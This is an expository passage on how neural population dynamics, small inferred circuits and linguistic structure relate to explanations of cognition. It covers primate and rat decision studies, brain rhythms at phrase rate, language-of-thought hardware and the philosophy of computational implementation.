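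While the dots were on the screen, the state moved gradually along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two targets. It also moved out along the motion and colour axes, further when the evidence was stronger. By the time the dots disappeared, it had returned along those two axes but kept its position on the choice axis. Each of the three axes pointed in nearly the same direction in both contexts, although the paths for the two contexts ran through different parts of the space.

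The irrelevant signal still reached the prefrontal cortex. It was somewhat weaker than the relevant one, but the difference was too small to explain the monkeys' behaviour. Strong motion in the colour context pushed the state further along the motion axis than moderate motion did in the motion context, yet only the moderate motion had a large effect on the choice. Early filtering can't easily explain this. The results also count against two other proposals, in which the context rotates either the motion axis or the choice axis until the two line up. The evidence was weaker for colour than for motion, because in one of the two monkeys the colour signal looked much like the choice signal, as early filtering would predict.

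### The line attractor and the selection vector

Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network on a similar task to find out how the same signal could affect the choice in one context but not in the other. The network was *recurrent*, which means its units feed back into one another, so its activity at one moment depends on its activity a moment before. It received noisy motion and colour signals and a context signal. Training rewarded only the right answer and did not specify how to reach it. The trained network's activity followed paths much like those of the monkeys' neurons, except that its motion and colour signals lasted as long as the input, while the monkeys' faded earlier.

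The researchers then looked for states in which the network would stay if it received no sensory input. In each context, they found a row of such states along the choice axis, called a *line attractor*, with a stable end point for each of the two choices. It works like the ring in the fly's compass, but its positions stand for the evidence gathered so far. Evidence for one choice moves the state towards the end point for that choice, and when the evidence pauses, the state stays where it is.

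A brief pulse of motion initially pushed the network's state about the same distance along the line whether or not motion was relevant. As the state then relaxed back onto the line, it moved further in the same direction if motion was relevant, or returned to where it had started if motion was irrelevant.

A system with two dimensions can do the same. Let x be the position along the line and y the distance from it:

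$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y$$

The number c is 1 in the motion context and −1 in the colour context. When y is zero, the state doesn't change, so it can rest at any value of x. Suppose a pulse of motion towards the right-hand target moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1). As y shrinks back to zero, it raises x by a total of 1 in the motion context and lowers it by the same amount in the colour context. So x comes to rest at 2 if the monkey is judging motion and at 0 if it is judging colour. If a pulse of colour evidence for the same target instead moves the state to (1, −1), x ends at 0 in the motion context and at 2 in the colour context.

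There is a short way to calculate where the state will end up. The *selection vector* **s** is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. A pulse **i** eventually moves the state along the line by

$$\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{i} = s_x i_x + s_y i_y$$

For the motion pulse, this gives 1 + 1 = 2 in the motion context and 1 − 1 = 0 in the colour context. After three rightward motion pulses and one leftward pulse, the state is at 4 in the motion context, no matter how many colour pulses arrived in between.

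In this example I set c by hand. The trained network can't change c this way because its weights are the same in both contexts. Instead, the context signal moves the network's activity to another part of the state space. Each unit's output is a curved function of its total input, so the units respond differently to small changes in input there, and the selection vector points in a different direction. The network also has enough dimensions to represent motion and colour along separate axes.

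The same dynamics therefore select the evidence and accumulate it, so the network has no separate filter followed by an adder. We can still describe the network in terms of representations and operations. The position on the line represents the accumulated evidence, and the operation adds whichever evidence the context makes relevant. The calculation above treats the curved responses as straight near each resting state, but *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) found a similar mechanism in trained networks without this approximation.

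### Two views of what explains cognition

In 2021 David Barack, a philosopher and neuroscientist, and John Krakauer used this kind of research to contrast two views of how brains produce cognition. They named the *Sherringtonian* view after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing connections between neurons. On this view, cognition consists of operations that specific neurons perform on signals, passing the results along specific connections. They named the *Hopfieldian* view after John Hopfield, who showed how networks could compute by settling into attractors. On this view, cognition consists of movement within representational spaces, or transformations between them, and populations of neurons implement those spaces.

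Research on simpler decisions, in which monkeys judge moving dots, illustrates the Sherringtonian view. Motion-sensitive neurons in the visual area MT send signals to the lateral intraparietal area, where neurons add up the evidence over time. When the total reaches a threshold, the monkey moves its eyes. A Hopfieldian would describe the same decision as a path along a choice axis, without attributing the addition to particular cells.

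On both views, single neurons and populations matter, but the views differ over what belongs in the first explanation. Barack and Krakauer compare this to a ball breaking a window. The ball's speed and hardness explain the break, and its molecules explain its hardness, but one can explain the break without mentioning the molecules. In the same way, they argue, movement through a space explains the choice, and the wiring explains the space.

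Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view, partly because the Sherringtonian view would need so many circuits. People can wave to greet someone or to call for help. If each meaning belongs to its own neuron, each needs its own route to the arm, and the number of routes grows with every new combination of a thought and an action. The thought that snow is white raises a similar problem. It is implausible that one neuron represents the whole thought, but if one neuron represents snow and another white, no neuron represents their combination. These arguments are effective against a view that gives meanings only to single neurons, but less so against the view that several neurons can represent something together because of how they are connected. Barack and Krakauer accept that a Sherringtonian can use population codes of this kind.

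Their experimental evidence is more persuasive. In one study, monkeys had to remember a sequence of two pictures. The activity of their prefrontal neurons varied along more independent dimensions on correct trials than on error trials. This difference disappeared when the analysis left out the neurons' responses to particular combinations of conditions. The number of dimensions helps to explain the errors, and it is a property of the population rather than of any single neuron. Paths through a state space also look much the same whichever sample of neurons researchers record, which would be surprising if the explanation depended on what each cell does.

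Barack and Krakauer add that the Hopfieldian view covers more systems, since one can redescribe any circuit as movement through a state space. But Watt's governor also moves through a state space, as its arm angle and speed change while the engine settles, so such a path is no evidence of cognition. For something to count as a representation, Barack and Krakauer also require that it can be wrong and can occur without its usual cause. The monkeys' position on the choice axis is a good candidate because it outlasts the dots, while their motion signal is a weaker one because it fades before the dots disappear.

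The main objection to the Hopfieldian view is that it does not explain how cells carry out the computations it describes. CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), a proposal for a conference workshop in which both Barack and Krakauer took part, lists three things the view has yet to account for: the different jobs of different cell types, the tuning of single neurons, and the circuits that give rise to representational spaces. Researchers have traced such a circuit for the fly's compass, but nobody has identified the cells that would hold a line attractor in the monkey.

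Barack and Krakauer would reply that these details belong to a lower-level explanation. That is reasonable if the population account already explains how the animal selects the evidence. But Mante and colleagues found their selection vector in the artificial network, and inferred that the monkeys have one because activity followed similar paths in both. If other mechanisms produce similar paths, the account is incomplete even as a description of the computation.

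### Rats that solve the same task differently

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), including Mante and Sussillo, showed in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* that other mechanisms do. They trained rats on a version of the task that used sound. For 1.3 seconds, a rat heard short tones at an average rate of 40 a second, each from the left or the right and either high or low. In some blocks of trials, the rat had to turn towards the side that had played more tones. In others, it had to turn right if more of the tones were high and left if more were low. The rats performed about as well as the monkeys, and recordings from their frontal cortex gave similar paths through state space.

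The formula **s**·**i** shows what the possible mechanisms are. For evidence to count more when it is relevant, the context must change the selection vector, the input or both. A change in the input can be along the choice axis or perpendicular to it. In the example with motion and colour, each of these changes on its own can make a motion pulse worth 2 in the motion context and 0 in the colour context:

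| What the context changes | Motion context | Colour context | Difference in x at once | Difference in x after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | **s** = (1, 1), **i** = (1, 1) | **s** = (1, −1), **i** = (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Input, perpendicular to the choice axis | **s** = (1, 1), **i** = (1, 1) | **s** = (1, 1), **i** = (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Input, along the choice axis | **s** = (1, 1), **i** = (1, 1) | **s** = (1, 1), **i** = (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

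Any network that does the task with parallel choice axes in the two contexts uses one of these mechanisms or a mixture of them. The context must act within the area that makes the decision if it changes the selection vector, but it might act earlier, for instance in a sensory area, if it changes the input.

Pagan and colleagues also found a problem with the 2013 analysis of the network. It described each unit by its total input, before the curved function. Described this way, a sensory input has the same effect on a unit in every context, so all the change shows up in the selection vector. Describing the units by their outputs instead reveals changes in the effective input. With this method, 1,000 newly trained networks still relied mostly on the selection vector. But the researchers could also build networks that used any mixture of the three mechanisms, and all of these produced paths like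 the animals'. The original network's similarity to the monkeys is therefore only weak evidence that the monkeys use a selection vector. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) reached a compatible result from the monkey recordings. A model in which the context changed the recurrent dynamics fitted as well as one in which it subtly changed the inputs.

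Because the tones in the rats' task were separate, Pagan and colleagues could tell some of the mechanisms apart. They estimated how a single tone moved the state along the choice axis, and how quickly this effect came to differ between the contexts. The difference appeared almost at once in some rats and built up slowly in others. The speed also varied within individual rats, since the speed for location did not predict the speed for pitch. This is another example of degeneracy, like the crab's stomach circuit, so an average over the rats could describe a mechanism that none of them uses.

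This difference should affect the rats' choices. If the contexts diverge slowly, a tone just before the decision has no time to be selected, so it should influence the choice about equally whether or not it is relevant. If they diverge at once, relevance should matter as much for late tones as for early ones. The researchers measured the neural effect using tones from the first half of each trial and the behavioural effect using tones from the second half. The two measures were strongly correlated (−0.73) across two kinds of evidence in seven rats. The correlation is negative because a neural gap that grows after a tone corresponds to a behavioural gap that shrinks towards the decision. This is good support for the population account, because a measurement in state space predicted something about the rats' behaviour that we could not have guessed from how well they performed.

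The analysis cannot yet distinguish the first two rows of the table, because both start with no difference between the contexts and end with the same difference, and nobody can measure the selection vector directly in an animal. The analysis also covers only the accumulation of evidence. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, a 2025 study of rats, found that sensory input dominates the activity at first, and that the activity then mostly drives itself, in a nearly perpendicular direction. Evidence that arrived after the estimated time of this switch no longer affected the choice. A line attractor may therefore describe how a rat accumulates evidence but not how it commits to a choice.

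### Recovering a small circuit

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, tried to infer a circuit from the activity of a population of neurons. They assumed that each neuron's activity is a mixture of the activity of a few nodes, which excite and inhibit one another and together perform the task. They then used a computer program to search for the connections between nodes, and the way of mixing their activity, that best reproduced the recorded activity and the choices.

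They first applied this to artificial networks of 50 units trained on the colour and motion task. The small circuit had eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice, and it accounted for 96% of the variance in one network's activity. The rightward-motion and red nodes excited the right-choice node, and the leftward-motion and green nodes excited the left-choice node. The motion-context node inhibited both colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited both motion nodes.

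Each node stands for a pattern of activity across the whole network, and a connection between nodes sums up many connections between units. If W is the table of connections between units, and the patterns for two nodes are **q**₁ and **q**₂, the connection from the first node to the second is

$$w = \mathbf{q}_2^{\top} W\, \mathbf{q}_1$$

Suppose that the context node's pattern has strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 in two units, and a colour node's pattern has strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 in two others. The first context unit inhibits both colour units with a weight of −1. The second excites the first colour unit with a weight of 0.5 and has no connection to the other. The connection between the nodes is then

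$$0.6\,(-1\times0.8 + 0.5\times0.6) + 0.8\,(-1\times0.8) = -0.94$$

The context node inhibits the colour node, although one of the context node's units excites it. No single connection in the network corresponds to this inhibition.

Langdon and Engel could check this because they had the network's full table of connections, which the program had not used. The connections they calculated from this table closely matched those of the small circuit (a correlation of 0.89). They then weakened the pattern of connections that corresponded to inhibition of colour by the motion context. As expected from the small circuit, colour began to influence the network's judgements of motion. In 200 networks trained from different starting points, the circuits differed in detail, but all inhibited the irrelevant signal.

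When Langdon and Engel fitted the same model to the monkey recordings from 2013, they found the irrelevant signal strongly suppressed. This seems to contradict the original study, but that study used the axes that best matched the motion and colour on the screen, whereas Langdon and Engel used those on which the signals could interact to produce the choice. When they removed the interactions from their model, most of the suppression disappeared from the same data.

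Further tests on an artificial network suggest which axes of activity affect its choices. A decoder trained to read motion from the network detected a strong motion signal even when motion was irrelevant. Pushing the activity along the decoder's axis had little effect on the network's choices, while an equal push along the small circuit's motion axis changed them. As Ritchie and colleagues warned, information that can be decoded is not necessarily used. The original finding that irrelevant information reaches the monkeys' prefrontal cortex can still be right, but the brain may suppress that information where it would affect the choice.

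Inhibition and the selection vector may also be compatible explanations. Langdon and Engel found a selection vector in their networks too, and regard it as a local description of what the inhibition does. Pagan and colleagues classify an idealised version of the same circuit as changing the input in a direction perpendicular to the choice axis. When a context node silences a colour unit, we can say that the colour signal no longer gets into the unit's output if we describe the unit by that output, or that the network no longer passes the signal on if we describe the unit by its total input.

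### Whether the two views meet

Langdon and Engel join the two views in an artificial network. They begin with paths through a state space, derive a small circuit that produces those paths, locate that circuit in the connections between units, and change the behaviour by changing those connections. Their explanation includes a circuit with excitation and inhibition, as Sherringtonians want, without depending on what any single unit does, as Hopfieldians want. It also comes close to meeting the mechanists' mapping test, if a pattern of activity over many units can count as a component.

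The link is much less complete in the monkey. The eight-node circuit explains 11% of the variance in one monkey's recordings and 7% in the other's, so most of the activity reflects something else. Langdon and Engel could check their artificial circuit against the networks' table of connections, but nobody has such a table for the monkey's brain. Their best evidence that the suppression matters is that, when motion and colour pointed to different targets, the irrelevant signal was less suppressed on trials that the monkeys got wrong. We would expect this if a failure of suppression caused the errors, but it is still a correlation. The nodes also don't correspond to types of cell, so an anatomist can't tell from an inhibitory connection between them which inhibitory neurons to look for.

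Pagan and colleagues' work links the state space more firmly to behaviour than to cells. They describe it as a framework that does not specify a particular network, and each point in their range of solutions could be implemented in many ways. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, a 2025 study of primates, helps connect the state space to cells. It explains the varied firing of single neurons as different tuning to one shared decision variable, much as neurons in a visual area can be tuned differently to the same stimulus. It does not explain how the neurons' connections move that variable. A more direct test would be to push a monkey's prefrontal activity along the small circuit's motion axis, then along the axis a decoder finds, and see which changes the monkey's choice.

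## Sentence structure in the human brain

The phrase "old dogs and cats" can mean that only the dogs are old or that the cats are old too. The words and their order are the same either way, so linguists explain the two meanings by whether "old" groups with "dogs" alone or with "dogs and cats". They worked out such groupings from people's judgements about sentences, not from studying brains. Linking the groupings to neurons is harder than explaining the monkeys' choices between colour and motion, because only humans use sentences and researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people.

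### Two lists without known matches

Poeppel and Embick (2005), in *Defining the Relation Between Linguistics and Neuroscience*, present the problem as two lists. The linguists' list includes distinctive features (such as the vocal-cord vibration that separates "b" from "p"), syllables, noun phrases and clauses, along with operations such as putting words in order and building the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its parts. The neuroscientists' list includes neurons, groups of neurons and cortical columns, along with processes such as synchronised firing and the lasting strengthening of synapses. Poeppel and Embick knew of no one who had reduced an item on the linguists' list to one on the neuroscientists'. *Linguistics and human brain*, a 2026 review, still describes linguistic theories as hard to map onto neural activity.

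Syntax is hard to match to brain activity partly because linguists distinguish many operations within it, whereas brain researchers often study it as one thing. In one scanning experiment, volunteers judged whether an active sentence about a policeman arresting a thief meant the same as its passive version. For comparison, they judged pairs of sentences that differed in a single word, such as "lawyer" and "attorney". Part of Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, responded more strongly to the active-passive pairs. Many researchers concluded from such results that Broca's area is responsible for syntax. But it also responds when people distinguish speech sounds, imagine movements or listen to rhythms, so "syntax" is probably the wrong description of its function.

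Better instruments could fix a mismatch of grain, but Poeppel and Embick also describe a mismatch between the kinds of units that linguistics and neuroscience use. Linguists introduced the noun phrase to explain regularities in sentences, while anatomists introduced the neuron as a unit of tissue, and one neuron can take part in many different processes. Even a recording of every neuron in Broca's area would not show which activity was a noun phrase, just as Jonas and Kording did not find a microprocessor's instruction cycle in complete recordings of the chip.

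Poeppel and Embick think linguists can trust their categories without waiting for brain data. "The cat is on the hat" and "The hat is on the cat" have different structures whether or not brain scans can distinguish them. But they also think grammar is what brains compute in real time. If a grammatical theory describes steps that people's brains perform, brain data could in principle show that the theory is wrong.

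### Dividing grammar into smaller operations

Their solution is to look for computations that are simple enough for a group of neurons to perform and that also form part of grammar. Many linguists build sentences with an operation called Merge, which combines two items into one. For "old dogs eat meat", it produces

$$\{\text{old}, \text{dogs}\}, \qquad \{\text{eat}, \text{meat}\}, \qquad \{\{\text{old}, \text{dogs}\}, \{\text{eat}, \text{meat}\}\}$$

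The items in a set have no order, so another operation, linearisation, has to arrange them before anyone can say the sentence. English puts the verb "eat" before "meat", while Japanese puts the verb last. Planning a series of movements also requires putting them in order. Poeppel and Embick suggest that the same kind of circuit might do both jobs, which could explain why Broca's area responds during such different tasks. *Why Brain Oscillations Are Improving Our Understanding of Language* (2019) makes a similar division into three operations: Merge, labelling (which marks "old dogs" as a noun phrase) and search.

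This strategy has worked best for small units of sound. In a study that Poeppel and Embick describe, listeners heard speech sounds that all differed acoustically but fell into two categories, with and without vocal-cord vibration. Their brains appeared to use these categories within 180 milliseconds. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, cite distinctive features and syllables as units whose neural implementation researchers can now study methodically. They still consider it harder to match linguistic units to neural ones than to find where in the brain language happens. Researchers have identified the neurons that add turns in the fly's compass, but not yet any that perform Merge or linearisation.

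### Rhythms at the rate of phrases

In 2016 Nai Ding, Poeppel and colleagues tested whether the brain groups words into phrases and sentences as people listen. They synthesised Mandarin syllables separately and played them at a steady four per second (4 Hz). Every four syllables made a sentence, with a two-syllable noun phrase and a two-syllable verb phrase, so phrases came at 2 Hz and sentences at 1 Hz. No pauses or changes of intonation marked the boundaries, so only a listener who knew Mandarin could detect the slower rhythms.

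The researchers measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. In Chinese speakers, the activity had peaks at 1, 2 and 4 Hz. In English speakers who knew no Chinese, it had a peak only at 4 Hz. Chinese speakers also lacked the slower peaks when the syllables were in random order. A stream of two-syllable phrases that didn't form sentences produced a peak at 2 Hz but not at 1 Hz. English speakers did show the slower peaks when they listened to English sentences.

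Listeners might have been responding to how predictable each word was, since the first word of a new sentence is usually harder to guess than the next word of a familiar phrase. Ding and colleagues therefore made a small set of English sentences in which every part was equally predictable from the part before, even across sentence boundaries. After listeners memorised the rules for these sentences, their brain activity still peaked at the sentence rate.

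### Similar peaks from words alone

In 2018 Stefan Frank and Jinbiao Yang produced similar peaks with a model that never combines words into phrases. They represented each word by a vector calculated from the contexts in which it appears in a large collection of text, so words with similar uses had similar vectors. They put the vectors in the same order as the words in the experiment, allowed for variation in how quickly a listener recognises each word, and measured how strongly the numbers in the vectors rose and fell at each frequency.

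A simplified version with one number per word shows why this works. Suppose that the sentences all follow the pattern of "old dogs eat meat", and that adjectives have the value 0, nouns 2 and verbs 1. The sequence is then 0, 2, 1, 2, repeated once a second. For any four values $a, b, c, d$ repeated in this way, the strengths of the slow rhythms are proportional to

$$\text{1 Hz: } \sqrt{(a-c)^2+(b-d)^2} \qquad\qquad \text{2 Hz: } |a-b+c-d|$$

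These come to 1 and 3, so the sequence has both rhythms even though nothing has grouped the words. The rhythms arise because the same types of word recur at the same intervals. The model also explains why people who know no Chinese lack the slower peaks, since they don't recognise the words.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by swapping the words within each phrase, giving "dogs old meat eat". The sequence becomes 2, 0, 2, 1, and the formulas again give 1 and 3. A listener who responds only to types of word should therefore show the same peaks as before, but a listener who builds phrases should not, because the phrases are no longer grammatical. Chia-Wen Lo and colleagues ran this experiment in 2022 with 31 Mandarin speakers. Normal sentences produced the slow peaks and the swapped versions didn't, which is strong evidence that the properties of individual words don't fully explain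 the peaks.

But this doesn't show that the brain performs Merge. A system that had only learned which words usually follow each other would also respond differently to an unfamiliar order. Ten Oever, Kaushik and Martin (2022) describe an impasse in *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain*, because models that build hierarchical structures and models that learn associations between successive items can both predict the neural response. Silently grouping words into a rhythm may also contribute to the response. In another 2022 study, Anastasia Glushko, Poeppel and a colleague found a peak at the rate of this grouping but not at the rate of the syntactic structure.

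More informative experiments use sentences for which the theories make different predictions about activity after each word. In 2017 Matthew Nelson and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients as they read sentences one word at a time. If people merge words as soon as they can, a reader of "old dogs eat meat" has one item in mind after "old" and two after "dogs", which then merge into one. "Eat" and "meat" bring the total to three, and these also merge into one. In many language areas, activity rose with each word and fell when words could merge. At most sites in the left superior temporal and inferior frontal cortex, this account fitted the recordings better than models based on the probability of the next word.

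These results make it more likely that the brain builds phrases, but they don't identify a mechanism. In *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, van Bree (2023) compares such evidence to a car's speedometer, which accurately predicts the car's speed but doesn't move the car. The slow rhythms might likewise accompany phrase-building without contributing to it. In van Bree's view, we understand a mechanism when we know how to change its parts to get a different output. For example, an experimenter might shift the rhythm while someone listens to "old dogs and cats" and see whether the listener's interpretation changes.

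### Why symbols need memory

Any mechanism that builds phrases must keep earlier words available until later ones arrive. Classical computationalists, who think the mind works on symbols much as a digital computer does, argue more broadly from this kind of requirement. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that the dog bites the man can also think that the man bites the dog. This is easy to explain if thoughts consist of symbols that can fill different roles. A network that only links associated ideas would link "dog", "bites" and "man" in both cases, so it could not represent who bit whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks could at best be the hardware that runs a system of symbols.

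In 2009 Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King asked what such hardware would need. One of their main examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then runs straight back to its nest. An ant that has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north is 50 metres from home. The ant could be in far too many positions to have a ready-made response to each, so it must keep a running total. For each new leg of the trip, it has to read the stored total, add the leg and store the result. Gallistel and King doubted that changes in the strength of synapses could provide this kind of memory. A synapse's strength can reflect many past events together, and they saw no way for the brain to recover a particular number from it for use in a new calculation. Gallistel has since suggested that neurons might store numbers in molecules such as RNA.

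The argument that brains need a readable, writable memory is convincing, but the fly's compass, which stores a heading and adds each turn to it, suggests that such a memory doesn't require special molecules. Sentences are more demanding, because with a verb like "bite," almost any noun can be the one biting or the one bitten.

Networks can store such roles in graded activity, and Paul Smolensky and others have designed some that do. Suppose that "dog" is the pattern (1, 2) and "man" is the pattern (3, 1). One pair of neurons holds the sum **s** of the two patterns, and another pair holds the difference **d**, which is the biter minus the victim. For "dog bites man", **s** is (4, 3) and **d** is (−2, 1), where a negative number means less activity than usual. For "man bites dog", **s** is the same but **d** is (2, −1). Later neurons can then recover each role:

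$$\text{biter} = \frac{\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{d}}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{victim} = \frac{\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{d}}{2}$$

For "dog bites man", these give (1, 2) and (3, 1), which is correct. Each neuron's activity depends on both words, much as the monkeys' prefrontal neurons responded to mixtures of motion and choice. A little noise would change the answer only a little. This example shows that combinable parts don't require digital symbols, but it doesn't show that brains store sentences this way.

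### What hardware could do this?

*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) examines the idea that some thinking uses sentence-like representations. The classical version adds that these representations are digital, meaning they are strings of clearly distinct items from a fixed set, like letters. It also holds that the brain processes them according to their form. Piccinini thinks the arguments for this version have a gap. They show that a symbol system could explain some ability and that a particular kind of network couldn't, but they don't rule out that another kind of network could.

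He also argues that neurons don't work digitally. Spikes don't come in fixed time slots, so they don't form strings of digits, even though a neuron either fires or doesn't, like a 1 or a 0. The spikes' rate and timing matter most, and both vary continuously. Brains also lack anything like the precise clocks and control systems that synchronize a computer's parts.

Two readers of Piccinini's paper objected that graded neurons could still form a digital system at a higher level. Piccinini answers that this would require very careful coordination and that there is no evidence of it. The objection has some force, since a transistor's voltage also varies continuously and engineers make it behave as a switch. But the classical theorist has to show that brains do something similar. Piccinini allows that people following memorised instructions may come close to digital computation at a coarse level.

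Researchers have proposed several kinds of hardware:

- In 2020 Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues showed that groups of neurons that fire together could in principle carry out any computation a digital computer can. Piccinini places this work among models that neurophysiology doesn't yet support.
- In 2023 Nina Kazanina and Poeppel suggested that cells in and around the rat's hippocampus could supply the ingredients of a language of thought. A border cell, for example, might express "there is a border here", and combine with cells for places and objects. Piccinini replies that if these cells count as parts of a language, the idea has moved a long way from its original comparison with languages.
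- Piccinini's own suggestion is that the brain handles language with the same layered, interconnected populations it uses for everything else. He thinks some of their activity does mirror the structure of sentences, because people speak, understand speech and talk silently to themselves.

Piccinini also cites the success of large language models, which process language with continuous values instead of explicit symbols. This counts against the claim that only a classical system could handle language, but not against the need for readable memory, since a transformer keeps vectors for earlier tokens and reads from them in its attention steps.

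Elliot Murphy's ROSE model, also published in 2023, makes a more specific proposal about syntax. The name stands for representation, operation, structure and encoding:

1. Single neurons and small groups represent the basic features of words.
2. Fast rhythms, called gamma activity, carry out elementary operations that turn these features into units the brain can combine.
3. Slow rhythms, and the coupling of fast rhythms to them, build the units into phrases within phrases.
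4. Further coupling between frontal and temporal regions stores the finished structures in the places where the brain will use them.

Coupling here means that the strength or timing of one kind of activity depends on the phase of a slower rhythm. For example, neurons might fire mostly at the peak of a slow wave.

ROSE connects linguistic operations to processes on the neuroscientists' list, as Poeppel and Embick asked, and researchers could test these connections. But the model assigns operations to rhythms without showing in detail how a rhythm performs one. A detailed account would explain what makes the rhythms group "old" with "dogs" in one reading of "old dogs and cats" and with "dogs and cats" in the other.

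### Would a circuit explain "justice"?

Krakauer's doubt about ever drawing a circuit for "justice" applies to answers of this kind too. In his interview with Rutt, Krakauer says he can't even imagine a sentence about neurons that would make him feel he understood how thought works. Psychology might instead keep its own explanations, which philosophers call explanatory autonomy. Krakauer gives the example of Go, which he credits to David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute. The rules of Go explain why a move is good, and the players' brains are irrelevant to that explanation.

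A drawing of neurons can explain the knee jerk, a reflex with one trigger and one response. It's plausible that no such drawing will explain how people understand "justice". Someone who understands the word can tell that a bribed judge's verdict was unjust, that a legal punishment can still be unfair, and that "justice delayed" is a complaint. These abilities draw on knowledge of courts, promises, punishment and much else. A drawing would have to include all of this knowledge to explain "justice", which would make it too large for anyone to understand.

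The comparisons with Go and mathematics are less convincing. The rules of Go explain why a move is good, but not why a tired player missed it. Mathematics explains why Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but not how Andrew Wiles came to see the proof. Understanding a word, like missing a move or seeing a proof, happens in a person. It takes time, can go wrong and depends on the brain, so neuroscience is relevant to it in a way that it isn't to a theorem.

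Brain damage provides a better test. In semantic dementia, a disease that destroys tissue at the front of the temporal lobes, people gradually lose their knowledge of what words mean, usually specific knowledge before general. A patient may call a camel a horse, and later just an animal. In 2004 Timothy Rogers and colleagues reproduced this order in an artificial network that represented similar things with similar patterns of activity. Damage blurred the patterns, so the network confused a camel with a horse long before it confused an animal with a tool. This explains something about word meaning in terms of how a population of units represents it, without a diagram of which neuron connects to which. It fits the population-based, Hopfieldian view that Krakauer defended with Barack. So even if he is right about circuit diagrams, neuroscience may still help explain how people understand words.

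Krakauer's work on Parkinson's disease shows both the value and the limits of a psychological explanation. People with Parkinson's move slowly, and many researchers blamed a fault in the control of movement. Krakauer, Pietro Mazzoni and Anna Hristova studied patients' behaviour and found that they weren't slowing down to stay accurate. They concluded that the patients unconsciously preferred a slower pace, which is an explanation in terms of motivation. But this preference results from the disease, which kills neurons that produce dopamine, so explaining why patients came to prefer a slower pace also requires neuroscience.

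Researchers disagree about how far brain data should be able to overrule psychology. In Brain Inspired's *BI 084 György Buzsáki and David Poeppel* (2020), Buzsáki argues that neuroscientists have inherited terms such as "attention" from philosophers and psychologists, and that they should use brain mechanisms to decide which of these terms to keep. Poeppel gives psychological evidence equal status. He says researchers always begin with an idea of what they want to explain, study the brain, and then revise the idea. The research on phrases supports Poeppel's view. Ding and colleagues needed linguistics to know to look for activity at 1 and 2 Hz. Brain recordings then helped test whether people group words or only recognise them one by one, a psychological question that judgements about sentences had not settled.

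## Which algorithm does a small logic network implement?

Someone can know everything about a physical system's behaviour and still have a choice about what it computes. For example, an electronic gate might have two inputs and one output, each at a high or low voltage, with the output high only when both inputs are high. If high means 1 and low means 0, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0 and low means 1, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

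| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Measuring the voltages can't settle which reading is right, because both fit all four cases. In this example the choice is harmless, because the two readings are equivalent. Suppose the inputs come from two smoke detectors that keep their wires high while the air is clear, and a siren sounds when the output goes low. An engineer can say that the building is clear if both rooms are clear (AND), or that the building has smoke in it if either room does (OR).

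Even if high can mean 1 on one wire and 0 on another, relabelling lets the gate compute only eight of the 16 possible functions of two inputs. Exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, is not among them. XOR gives 1 for two of the four input combinations, whereas the gate's output is high for one and low for three, and relabelling cannot make that split even.

### Could a rock run a program?

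Some philosophers have argued that the choice is far wider than this. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of program that moves through a fixed set of states. In 1992 John Searle argued that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If these arguments are right, it is trivial to say that a brain implements a particular algorithm, because a rock also implements that algorithm.

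Putnam's argument depends on choosing the mapping after the fact. Suppose a program alternates between two states, "tick" and "tock", and a rock lies in the sun for four minutes. The rock gets slightly warmer each minute, so its physical state is always new. We can define "tick" as any state the rock was in during the first or third minute, and "tock" as any state it was in during the second or fourth. Under this mapping, the rock has gone through tick, tock, tick, tock, as the program requires.

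David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also hold for states that did not occur. A cash register that adds 37 and 14 would have printed 52 if the second price had been 15, and an addition program must get that case right too. The mapping for the rock covers only the four states the rock was actually in. Chalmers found that this requirement was still too weak, because a rock containing a reliable clock and a dial could meet it for simple automata. He therefore also required the program's state to have several components, such as the digits and the carry in a sum, each corresponding to a separate part of the object. These parts must affect one another as the program specifies.

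This rules out the rock, which has no part that acts as a carry. It doesn't rule out either reading of the gate, because both hold for every possible input. It also doesn't solve the more serious problem of the decimal and binary registers, which give the same outputs by different steps.

### Swapping values between runs

We have already met two ways to compute XOR, in connection with Lampinen and colleagues' hard features. With inputs a and b, algorithm A is

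$$h_1 = a \text{ OR } b, \qquad h_2 = a \text{ AND } b, \qquad y = h_1 \text{ AND NOT } h_2$$

and algorithm B is

$$h_1 = a \text{ AND NOT } b, \qquad h_2 = b \text{ AND NOT } a, \qquad y = h_1 \text{ OR } h_2$$

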